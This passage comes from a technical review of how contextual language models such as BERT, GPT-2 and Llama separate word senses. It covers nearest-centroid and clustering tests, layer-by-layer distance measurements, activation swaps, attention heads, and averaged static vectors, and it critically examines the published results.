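| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

At 128 dimensions, the learned projection loses almost nothing, and the random projection loses only about one point. Random projections roughly preserve all distances, so a good score at 128 dimensions does not require BERT to keep word senses in a small part of its space. At 32 and 16 dimensions, the learned projection scores three to four points higher than the random one, so some directions matter more than others for telling senses apart. However, 16 dimensions are barely enough to beat the most-frequent-sense baseline.

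### Joining two sentences

Other text in the same sentence can pull a word's vector towards the wrong sense. To measure this, Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went" in "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". They joined each pair with "and", then divided the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the correct sense's centroid by its similarity to the other sense's centroid. They counted a ratio below 1 as an error.

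In BERT's last layer, joining the sentences lowered the average ratio from 1.43 to 1.28 and raised the error rate from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence instead did not change the ratios, so length alone does not explain the effect. The learned projection lowered the error rates only slightly, to 2.27% before joining and 7.31% after.

These error rates are much lower than one would expect from an F1 of 71.1. The test compares only two senses at a time, and the centroids appear to include the test sentences themselves. The increase is more informative than either rate alone.

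Coenen and colleagues conclude that tokens absorb meaning indiscriminately from their neighbors. That seems too strong, because over 90% of the vectors stayed closer to the correct centroid even with a competing use of the word in the same sentence. The experiment also doesn't show whether the vector for the first "went" shifts because of the second "went" or because of the words around it. Replacing the second sentence with one on the same subject that doesn't contain "went" would help to distinguish these causes.

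The experiment also does not distinguish selection from construction, because the shift could come from extra weight on the wrong stored component or from content copied from the other half of the sentence.

### Nearest neighbors

Wiedemann and colleagues gave each occurrence the sense of the most similar labeled example, instead of averaging the examples. This makes errors easier to study because researchers can trace each decision to one sentence. The table shows F1 scores on three test sets.

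| Method | SensEval-2 | SensEval-3 | SemEval-2007, fine senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | 54.8 | 59.0 | 48.4 |
| Flair | 65.3 | 68.8 | 45.9 |
| ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 | 52.6 |
| BERT | 76.1 | 78.6 | 59.8 |

BERT leads ELMo by seven to nine points here, compared with one point in the test by Coenen and colleagues. Wiedemann and colleagues used the larger version of BERT and combined its last four layers, so the two comparisons are not equivalent. The first two test sets also come with their own training sentences, which average 11 and 33 per sense. The training examples for the third came from SemCor.

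Some of BERT's errors come from similarities unrelated to the word's sense. For instance, it matched a "grass bank" where a marine takes cover with a "river bank" lined with guns, apparently because both sentences are about soldiers. WordNet lists the two banks as different senses, a ridge and a slope, although the words could be interchangeable in that sentence.

Another supposed error pairs two sentences about property companies and their "land banks". One is labelled "supply or stock" and the other "financial institution", but both seem to mean a stock of land, so the second label is probably wrong and the vectors are correctly matched.

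As with static vectors, a trained classifier may detect senses that nearest neighbors miss. Wiedemann and colleagues suggest this is because the classifier can learn to ignore aspects of a vector unrelated to sense.

*Sparsity Makes Sense* (Berend, 2020) offers some support for this. Berend applied sparse coding to BERT's contextual vectors, with a dictionary of 3,000 directions and no negative weights. The method then uses labeled examples to score how much more often each direction occurs with each sense than it would by chance. A direction that is equally common with every sense scores zero and doesn't affect which sense is chosen, whereas it would still add to the distance from a centroid.

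This method reached an F1 of 78.8, but part of the improvement came from extra training data based on WordNet's definitions. It scored 75.7 with SemCor alone, compared with 73.8 for an earlier system that used ordinary centroids, so a fair estimate of the method's own contribution is about two points. Berend found that the scores linking directions to senses were crucial and that sparse coding alone was not enough. Applying the same scoring to ordinary vectors made the results much worse.

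### The effect of the sense list

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, repeated the nearest-centroid test with newer models and two lists of senses. They left out words with only one sense and, in the stricter version, senses with fewer than ten examples. BERT-base scored up to 69.7 on SemCor with WordNet's senses and 89.6 on examples from the Oxford Dictionary of English. The best model, DeBERTa-v3, scored 71.5 and 91.4. (These figures are for each model's best layer.)

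Changing the model thus changed the score by about two points, while changing the data and the list of senses changed it by about 20. The larger difference may come from the text as well as the lists, since SemCor consists of ordinary running text and a dictionary's examples may illustrate its senses more clearly. Whatever the cause, a score of 70 on SemCor is weak evidence of how well a model separates senses in general.

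The scores are also not directly comparable with the 71.1 of Coenen and colleagues, because Teglia and colleagues removed words with one sense, which make a test easier, and senses with few examples, which make it harder.

### Asking large models for the sense

Most tests of much larger models prompt the model for a word's sense instead of examining its vectors. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) gave models a sentence and WordNet's definitions of one of its words, and asked them to pick the right definition. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received no worked examples, with ConSeC, a system trained specifically for word sense disambiguation.

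| Test set | ConSeC | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests, with corrected labels | 83.0 | 82.3 |
| Hard cases from the standard tests | 7.4 | 45.6 |
| Texts from 42 subject areas | 56.6 | 76.8 |
| New set of news sentences | 82.2 | 84.3 |

Always choosing the most frequent sense scored 65.2 on the standard tests. The hard cases exaggerate GPT-4o's advantage because specialized systems had already failed them. On the rest of the standard tests, ConSeC led GPT-4o by 88.5 to 85.0. The new sentences from the news give a better comparison, and GPT-4o's small lead on them also makes it unlikely that its other scores came from memorizing the tests.

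Meconi and colleagues report that GPT-4o did worse than an expert annotator on a sample. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its scores are not the limit for current models. Navigli (2026) concludes in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* that leading models match specialized systems but still often misclassify a word's less common senses.

Some of the errors concern how WordNet divides a word's meanings into senses. For "five men and women", GPT-4o chose the definition of "man" as any human being instead of an adult male. When models could explain a word's meaning in their own words instead of choosing from a list, human judges accepted up to 98% of the explanations.

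The order of the definitions also affects scores, especially for small models. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the list, the average score across all models fell from 76.5 to 74.7, but the score of a Llama model with one billion parameters fell from 56.3 to 40.4. WordNet usually lists common senses first, so a model that tends to pick early options gets many answers right without using the sentence.

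A correct answer does not show that the model's vector for the word separates the senses, because the model also processes the definitions and can compare them with the sentence at later positions and over many layers. This matters most for GPT-type models, because when the clue comes after the word, they could answer correctly even if the vector at the word were still ambiguous.

### Clustering without labels

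Word sense induction is a stricter test because the program must work out which senses a word has, and how many, without being given a list. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) argues that the usual test sets make the task unrealistic because they consist mainly of ambiguous words. In ordinary text, many words occur in only one sense, and a program must also discover which ones.

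They therefore drew random nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor and kept all of each word's occurrences. Their development set has 1,271 words and 15,308 occurrences, with an average of 1.94 senses per word. The scoring works occurrence by occurrence. If $C_i$ is the cluster that contains occurrence $i$ and $S_i$ is the set of all occurrences with the same sense, then

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|C_i \cap S_i|}{|C_i|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|C_i \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

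where $N$ is the number of occurrences. Precision, $P$, falls when a cluster mixes senses, and recall, $R$, falls when a sense is spread over several clusters. The table shows $F$ multiplied by 100.

| Method | Verbs | Adjectives | Nouns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 65.7 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| BERT-large, agglomerative clustering | 65.8 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| BERT-large, X-means clustering | 63.2 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 70.2 |

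Agglomerative clustering merges the most similar groups step by step, and X-means splits groups as long as the split seems worthwhile. Neither beats putting all of a word's uses in one cluster, except on verbs, which have the most senses, and there the gain is only 0.1 points. The best earlier system, PolyLM, scored 73.0. GPT-4o scored 66.9 when it was given all of a word's sentences at once and had to group them. This tests handling a long list as well as recognizing senses, and the smaller Llama models tended to lose track of the task after about 300 sentences.

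Adding up to 150 unlabeled sentences per word from Wikibooks raised BERT's score to 73.6, the same as the score for putting all of a word's examples in one cluster. On a separate test set, BERT scored 74.0, slightly below the 74.4 for one cluster per word. Only methods that used Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, did better. The best of them scored 76.0 on the test set. It trained BERT further on Wiktionary's examples, kept examples of the same dictionary sense together, and took the number of clusters from the dictionary.

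Clustering works better on words chosen for their ambiguity. On the SemEval-2010 data from the previous section, the static methods had V-measures of at most 14.5, while Mosolova and colleagues report 43.6 for PolyLM. Scores on that test are hard to interpret, though, because putting every use of a word in one cluster gets a V-measure of 0 but an F-score of 63.5, higher than any of the static methods.

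### Why good classification and poor clustering can go together

Suppose each occurrence of "bank" has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the financial sense and −1 for the river sense. The second is 3 in news articles and −3 in novels, regardless of sense. If each sense occurs equally often in news articles and novels, the second coordinate averages to 0, so the sense centroids are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A financial use in a news article, at (1, 3), is 3 units from the correct centroid and about 3.6 from the other. These distances are the same for every occurrence, so the nearest-centroid method classifies them all correctly.

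A program that looks for two compact clusters will separate news from novels rather than one sense from the other, because the news and novel groups are 6 units apart and the senses only 2. This pattern in the vectors is real, but the test scores how well the program separates senses. Labels solve this problem by showing which differences matter. The same example explains the mistake with the soldiers' banks. If the only labeled financial uses came from novels, a financial use in the news would be closest to a river use in the news.

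Clustering is even harder when some senses are more frequent than others. The table shows how different clusterings would score for a word with 100 occurrences, 80 in one sense and 20 in another.

| Clustering | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Two clusters, 90% of each sense placed correctly | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Two clusters, 85% of each sense placed correctly | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
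| Two equal clusters unrelated to sense | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

When a word's occurrences are divided into two clusters, about 88% of them must be placed correctly to match the score of a single cluster. For a word with only one sense, a single cluster scores 1, the maximum, and splitting it in half lowers the score to 0.67. A program that tries to split every word therefore scores much lower on the many words that have only one sense.

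Choosing the number of clusters is part of the difficulty. Mosolova and colleagues' agglomerative method chooses it with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so it can't show that all of a word's uses belong in a single cluster.

Further training on Wiktionary, which teaches BERT to give similar vectors to examples of the same sense, raised the agglomerative score for verbs from 65.8 to 67.8. We would expect this if differences unrelated to sense had dominated the distances between vectors. But the score for adjectives fell slightly, from 75.7 to 75.5, and Mosolova and colleagues did not measure how much of the failure comes from such differences and how much from the frequencies of the senses.

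### Comparisons with human judgments

Classification and clustering both treat two uses of a word as having either the same sense or different senses. People can also judge how closely two uses are related, and comparing vectors with these judgments gives a test that depends less on how a dictionary divides a word into senses.

Nair and colleagues asked people to arrange a word's WordNet senses on a screen, placing related senses closer together. These distances correlated with those between the same senses in BERT's vector space. Homonyms, such as the two meanings of "bat", were also farther apart in BERT than related senses, such as chicken the animal and chicken the meat.

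In *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen collected ratings of relatedness for 112 ambiguous words in 672 pairs of sentences. Cosine distances from BERT and ELMo correlated with the ratings, but they underestimated how similar people found uses of the same sense and overestimated how similar people found homonyms. This fits the idea that contextual vectors include much besides the sense, so that differences in topic or grammar push apart uses that people consider the same, while their shared word form keeps homonyms close.

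*Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, by Haber and Poesio, reports that people rate related senses as less similar than two uses of one sense but more similar than homonyms. The ratings also differ between kinds of polysemy. Of the models they tested, the larger version of BERT matched the ratings best. Its vectors clearly separated homonyms and the senses in some kinds of polysemy, but consistently failed to separate the senses in other kinds.

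Classification shows a similar difference between homonymy and polysemy. According to Teglia and colleagues, *Analyzing Homonymy Disambiguation Capabilities of Pretrained Language Models*, by Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, reports an accuracy of up to 95% on homonyms without further training. Similar models score only about 70 on SemCor, though the tests differ in more than the kind of ambiguity.

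For larger models, the nearest equivalent is the WiC test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models pairs of sentences based on Loureiro and colleagues' 20 nouns and asked for an explanation before each answer. The models were right 78.5% of the time on average, and 84.9% when they also received a list of the word's senses. Most of their errors were pairs with the same meaning that they judged to be different. With the list, they recognized 95% of the pairs with different meanings but only 74% of the pairs with the same meaning.

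The same models chose the right sense in a single sentence 92.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues take the gap between 92.7% and 84.9% as a sign that comparing two uses is harder than identifying one. Part of the gap arises because comparing two uses requires two correct choices. When the models chose a sense for each sentence separately and a program compared the choices, their average accuracy was about 89%, so the comparison itself accounts for roughly four of the eight points.

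Zhou and colleagues then had people review a sample of the models' errors. The reviewers judged the model correct in 76 of 140 cases on pairs built from WordNet's finer senses, and in 39 of 120 on the 20 nouns. They had read the model's explanation first, which may have persuaded some of them, and one person reviewed most of the cases. Still, many of the disputed pairs depended on how finely to divide a meaning. For example, two uses of "club" were labeled the same because both refer to an organized group, while the model distinguished a social or sports club from a body that makes administrative decisions.

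## How senses come apart from layer to layer

Most of the tests in the previous section used one vector per occurrence, taken from a model's last layers or from its best layer. But a transformer produces a vector for the word after every layer, and comparing these vectors shows where in the network the word's senses separate.

### "Lamb" in two sentences

*RAW-C* pairs the sentences "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". "Lamb" has the same input embedding and the same position in both, so the model starts from identical vectors for the word. Any later difference must come from the context, as the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* points out. The starting vector already mixes meanings. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the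 nearest neighbors of "suit" in BERT's embedding table include both "lawsuit" and "slacks".

Each layer first adds the output of attention to the running sum, then adds the output of the feed-forward layer. In the equations of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the feed-forward layer receives the sum after attention has changed it. The feed-forward layer can therefore enlarge a small difference between the two uses.

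Suppose a vector has one coordinate for food and one for animals, and "lamb" starts at (1, 1). Attention adds (0.5, 0) from "marinated" in one sentence and (0, 0.5) from "friendly" in another, which gives (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5). The feed-forward layer then raises the larger coordinate and lowers the smaller one by 0.5 each, producing (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). The cosine between the two uses falls from 1 to 0.92 after attention and to 0.47 after the feed-forward layer.

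In this invented layer, attention adds food content from "marinated" to "lamb", and the feed-forward sublayer reweights two components that "lamb" had from the start.

### When the clue comes after the word

In a GPT-type model, the vector at "bank" receives nothing from later words, so at every layer it is the same in "The bank of the river" as in "The bank raised its rates". More layers or parameters cannot change this. The model can still resolve the ambiguity at "river" and later words, because the vectors there can draw on "bank" through attention.

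One remedy is to give the model the text twice. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) takes the vectors from the second copy, where the vector for "bank" can reflect "river" from the first copy even if "river" comes after "bank" in the text. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues) uses repetition for tasks that require a label for every word. Without such a remedy, an experiment on a left-to-right model has to put the clue before the ambiguous word, or it will measure something other than the word's sense.

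### Early results from BERT

BERT reads in both directions, so it avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues measured how well each layer of the 12-layer BERT-base represents a word's meaning in context. They trained classifiers on each layer's contextual vectors to detect Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' 34 Wikipedia-based classes, such as organization and food.

The F1 score rose from layer to layer and reached almost 0.85. The rise was steepest in the lower layers, with a gain of four points between layer 0 and layer 1, and the top two layers added very little. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those two layers mainly serve BERT's training task of predicting hidden words. The vectors may still change there, since the score only reflects changes that help the classifier tell the 34 classes apart.

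The baseline was an average of the input embeddings of all the tokens in the sentence. BERT's layer 0 did slightly worse than this average, while its best layer scored 0.16 higher. An average of fastText vectors beat BERT's first two layers. This is consistent with the 20-noun test, where averaged static vectors did surprisingly well, and suggests that BERT uses context better than an average does only after a few layers.

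Zhao and colleagues also shortened the text around the word. The two to four nearest words on each side gave most of the benefit of context, and longer contexts added little. In "The Azande speak Zande", two words on each side were enough to identify "Zande" as a language rather than a people, because they include "speak". But the classes are broad, and finer distinctions may need more text.

The pattern across layers also depends on the sentences tested. In *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024) first used short sentences with the ambiguous word as the second word, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". Linear classifiers identified the sense best in BERT's middle and upper layers. On longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, accuracy was about the same in every layer. The researchers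 suspect that uneven sense frequencies in the longer sentences hid any differences between layers, but they warn against generalizing from one kind of sentence.

They also found that, for two uses of a word in different senses, the average cosine was 0.63 between attention outputs and 0.86 between whole-layer outputs. We would expect this if each layer adds a context-specific vector to a sum that is largely the same for both uses.

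### A peak in the middle layers

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters, 12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion, 28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion, 64 layers). For each model, they used about 160 pairs of sentences with homonyms and about 90 pairs with words such as "mouse", whose newer meaning developed from an older one.

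They took two measurements at the ambiguous word in every layer. One was the cosine distance between its vectors in the two sentences. For the other, they fed each layer's vector directly into the model's output step, as if it came from the last layer, and compared the resulting predictions of the next token. If the predictions are $P$ and $Q$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

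$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is 0 when the predictions are identical and has no upper limit. The table shows the results for homonyms.

| Model | Distance, early layers | Distance, middle | Distance, late | Divergence, early layers | Divergence, middle | Divergence, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
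| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

(The GPT-2 figures are means and the others medians. For Llama and Qwen, the divergence is a rank between 0 and 1, because some of the raw values were infinite.)

In all three models, the vectors for the two uses are farthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back together, while the predictions keep diverging. Words like "mouse" showed nearly the same pattern. Scott and colleagues say the predictions differ most in exactly the layers where the vectors differ least, which overstates their results. In GPT-2, the distance between the vectors is more than twice as large in the late layers as in the early ones. In Llama, the early and late distances are the same, and in Qwen the distance rises again in the last layer.

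Two vectors can become more alike from one layer to a later one while the predictions from them become more different, because cosine similarity treats all directions equally and the model's output step does not. Suppose the output step chooses only between "muddy" and "closed", and scores them at 5 and −5 times the third coordinate. In a middle layer, the two uses of "bank" have the vectors (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0). Their cosine distance is 0.40, but the predictions are identical because both third coordinates are 0. In a late layer, the vectors are (1, 0, 0.3) and (1, 0, −0.3). The distance has fallen to 0.17, but the probability of "muddy" is now 95% for the first use and 5% for the second.

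A small cosine distance in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that a model has confused two senses. Many search systems compare texts by the cosine similarity of late-layer vectors. Scott and colleagues suggest using middle layers instead, or adding information from the model's predictions. They did not test this on a search system, and such systems usually represent a whole text with one vector, often from a model trained further for the purpose.

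The growing divergence between the predictions may also have little to do with ambiguity. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that predictions from early layers consist largely of the ten most frequent tokens, and that rarer tokens appear as later layers take in more context. Almost any two sentences would then produce similar predictions early on and different ones later. Scott and colleagues did not measure the divergence for words with a single sense, so we don't know how much of the increase comes from the model separating senses.

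### The word-order control

Scott and colleagues ran a control for cosine distance, using Llama. They measured how far the vector for "cat" moves between "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where the word's position and grammatical role change but its sense does not. The last column of the table shows the homonym result minus the control.

| Llama layers | Homonyms | Reordered sentences | Difference |
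|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.483 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| Middle | 0.546 | 0.223 | 0.323 |
| Late | 0.482 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

The homonyms were farther apart than the control in every layer, so position and role cannot explain the whole distance. But the control distance also peaks in the middle layers. After we subtract it, the remaining distance is largest in the early layers and shrinks in later ones. At least in Llama, the middle-layer peak may therefore be a general property of contextual vectors rather than a stage at which the model separates senses.

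The control is also too mild, because reordering a sentence keeps the same words, whereas the two sentences for a homonym share very few. A word like "pork" would probably also move far between two unrelated sentences. Many of the homonyms also change part of speech, as "rose" does between "The rose smells beautiful" and a sentence in which a man rose, while "cat" is always a noun.

A more basic problem is that some of the sentences put the clue to the sense after the ambiguous word. Scott and colleagues list "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing" among the pairs they used for all three models. The model has received the same words up to "cast" in both sentences, so the vectors there must be identical in every layer, and the pair adds only zeros to the average distance. Another pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money".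 At "bank", the model has received only "The" in one case and "I need to go to the" in the other, so the distance doesn't reflect the difference between the two senses. Pairs like "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall" put the clue first, so they do test the sense. A separate analysis of those pairs would show whether the distance still peaks in the middle layers.

### Swapping activations between sentences

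A difference between two vectors may have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Scott and colleagues ran the model on one sentence and saved the running sum at one position after a given layer. They then ran the model on the other sentence, replaced the running sum at the same position and layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the saved vector carries the information that determines the predictions, the predictions should change to those for the first sentence.

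The table shows what share of the ten most probable next tokens matched the source sentence after a swap. It covers 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model, and the ranges give the results for the two directions of swapping.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

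Scott and colleagues stress that in the late layers, a swap changes nearly all of the predictions even though the vectors are more alike. The design of a transformer makes this result almost inevitable, because after the last layer the running sum at a position alone determines the prediction there. Swapping the sum therefore swaps the prediction completely. The result confirms that the late vectors still differ in ways that affect the output, but it would be just as strong for two sentences without any ambiguous words.

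The middle layers are more informative because the model could still have used the rest of the sentence to override the swap there. It mostly didn't, so by then the swapped vector already held most of the information that decides the next token. The early-layer figures may not reflect any effect of the swap, since the experiment included only pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 before the swap.

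It is less clear that the swaps concern the ambiguous word. Scott and colleagues give the example of "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Swapping the vectors at "bank" would change nothing, because they are identical. Swapping those at the last word would change the predictions, but it would exchange "money" for "fishing" rather than one sense of "bank" for another.

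### Removing layers

Scott and colleagues also set the activations of one layer at a time to zero, leaving the first two to four layers intact, and measured how much of the difference between the two uses was lost in later layers. In GPT-2, zeroing a layer in the first half removed nearly all of the cosine distance, while zeroing a late layer removed about 10%. Qwen was similar. The loss was near 100% for layers up to about layer 30 and about 5% for late layers. In Llama, no group of layers accounted for more than about 14% of the distance, but zeroing almost any layer removed 95% to 100% of the divergence between the predictions.

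The three models seem to depend on different layers, and Scott and colleagues found nothing in the models' designs that explains the difference. Llama and Qwen have the most similar designs, but Qwen behaved like GPT-2. The intervention is also crude because, as they describe it, it sets the running sum to zero, which deletes everything the earlier layers built as well as what that layer added. A large loss therefore doesn't show that the layer separates senses. Leaving out only that layer's attention and feed-forward outputs would be a better test.

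### The best layer differs between models

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, made the comparison that is missing from the word-order control. They had language models write ten sentences for each of a homonym's two senses, so they could compare uses in the same sense as well as uses in different senses. Their score for a layer is

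$$D = (S_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}}) - (S_{\text{cross}} - B_{\text{cross}})$$

where $S$ is the average similarity in degrees (90 minus the angle between two vectors) and $B$ is the same average for randomly chosen words from the same sentences. Subtracting $B$ matters because contextual vectors tend to point in similar directions, which makes even unrelated words look alike. A score of 20 means that uses in the same sense are about 20 degrees closer than uses in different senses, after this correction. The table shows seven of the 21 models.

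| Model | Parameters | Best layer for English | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 21 of 24 | 13.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 434 million | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 6 of 28 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |

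The best layer ranges from about a fifth of the way through the network to the end. It can vary even within a model, as in Llama-3.2-3B, which separated Chinese homonyms best at layer 23. The curves for Llama and Qwen rise and then fall, like those of Scott and colleagues, but peak earlier. In GPT-2, the score is highest in the upper layers, so the late decline in raw distance does not necessarily mean that the senses are harder to tell apart there.

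In English, BERT and DeBERTa, which read in both directions, separate homonyms better than much larger left-to-right models. Ma and colleagues conclude that this is true of models that read in both directions, but RoBERTa-large also does so and scored lower than every Llama and Qwen model. The left-to-right models are also at a disadvantage when the clue to a homonym's meaning comes after it. A test using only sentences where the clue comes before the homonym would show how much of DeBERTa's lead comes from access to later words.

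The models separated homonyms more easily when the two senses were different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the action. In English, this advantage nearly always peaked in an earlier layer than the overall score did. Some of the separation in earlier layers is therefore probably grammatical, which is another reason to be careful with pairs like "the rose" and "he rose".

### Attention heads that find the clue

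These curves don't show which parts of the model disambiguate words. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that do this in Pythia, a family of left-to-right models with public snapshots from throughout training. They used only the nouns in *RAW-C*, because the word that signals the sense comes right before the noun, as in "marinated lamb". They measured disambiguation by how much of the variation in people's relatedness ratings the cosine distances could explain.

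The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, explained 15% of the variation, and one with 410 million explained 52%. The best, with 6.9 billion, reached 60%, close to the 64% for agreement between people. In the 410-million model, the distances in the last layer matched the ratings best, so late layers do not always lose differences in meaning. The scores jumped around training steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the smallest model had nearly reached its final score.

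In that model, two heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly from the noun to the clue at about the same time. One eventually placed 76% of its attention there on average. That alone is weak evidence, because many things improve early in training, and a head that always attends to the previous word would show the same pattern.

Rivière and Trott therefore separated the clue from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head with 76% now attended mainly to "of", so it seems to depend mostly on position, while the other head still attended to "friendly". When the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", different heads attended to it. The 410-million-parameter model had some heads that attended to the clue in all these cases. These heads may be more general, or they may attend to any informative word nearby. Rivière and Trott did not check whether the heads behave the same way with unambiguous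 nouns, as in "marinated pork".

Zeroing the weights that determine where each head attends tests whether the heads matter. In the smallest model, disabling the two heads this way reduced the explained variation by about three percentage points more than disabling two others in the same layer, a sizable loss for a model that explains only 15%. In the larger model, disabling the six most promising heads reduced it by only about 0.1 points more than disabling comparison heads, and made no measurable difference in the best layer. Other heads may serve the same function there, or the six may not be important.

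This is direct evidence that particular heads contribute to disambiguation, at least in a very small model, but it doesn't show what they contribute. The weights that Rivière and Trott changed control where a head attends, while other weights control what it copies. A head that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" could add information about cooking, or a signal that leads later layers to strengthen the meat component already in "lamb".

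### How attention and feed-forward layers share the work

Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated these two steps for the simpler problem of how a model recognizes a word that arrives in pieces. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, they split words that Llama 2 normally treats as single tokens. "Poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". They then checked whether the vector at the last piece came to resemble the model's usual vector for the whole word. It did for "poor" but not for "error".

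Next, they copied the output of one component at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Copying the attention output of layer 1 moved the result 53% of the way to "poor". For pairs that share their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, but copying the feed-forward output of the same layer moved it 53%. So attention carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines the two into a word. The attention output barely resembled the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.05 for the three most important heads.

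This looks like construction, because so many words end in "or" that the token's input embedding probably contains little about being poor. It shows that a transformer's early layers can build a meaning from its parts, but not that they do so for "lamb", whose embedding may already contain both the animal and the meat senses. Busigin and Pinter also tried ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the attention output closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. But "the" and "a" hardly change the meaning of "cat". The method could be extended to word senses by copying only the attention output at "lamb" from "marinated lamb" into "friendly lamb", and then only the feed-forward output.

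## How much of the word's own vector stays in every context

A contextual vector depends partly on the word and partly on the sentence around it. Published estimates of the word's share range from under 5% to well over half, mainly because the studies measure different quantities.

### The average of a word's uses

Suppose a word occurs $n$ times, $n_s$ of them in sense $s$. Its average contextual vector is

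$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\,\mu_s$$

where $\mu_s$ is the centroid of sense $s$. The average is therefore a sum of the sense centroids, weighted by frequency. Theorem 2 gives static vectors the same form, but it needs assumptions about text and training, while this is only arithmetic.

For example, suppose "bank" occurs ten times. The eight financial uses have the centroid (5, 1, 0), and the two river uses have the centroid (0, 1, 5). The average of all ten is 0.8 × (5, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1, 5) = (4, 1, 1). The second coordinate, which both senses share, stays at 1, while the third, which only the river sense has, shrinks from 5 to 1.

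Averaging a word's activations across its uses gives a mixture of its senses, however the model produced those activations. This happens even with the invented word "blick", whose input embedding holds no senses. So a mixture in the average is not evidence that the model selected among stored senses.

The average is a weighted sum of the groups' centroids however we group the ten sentences, whether by sense or by the day of the week they were written. As with static vectors, the average does not determine those centroids, even if the weights are known.

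### Static vectors made from contextual ones

Averaging a word's vectors across sentences should cancel much of what is specific to each one and leave a usable static vector. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tested this on 2,005 words from four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table shows the rank correlation between cosine similarities and those ratings.

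| Vectors | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |
| GloVe | 0.687 | 0.607 | 0.371 | 0.227 |
| BERT-base average, layer 1 | 0.721 | 0.704 | 0.502 | 0.355 |
| BERT-large average, layer 6 | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.512 | 0.406 |
| GPT-2 Small average, best layer per test | 0.516 | 0.640 | 0.455 | 0.313 |

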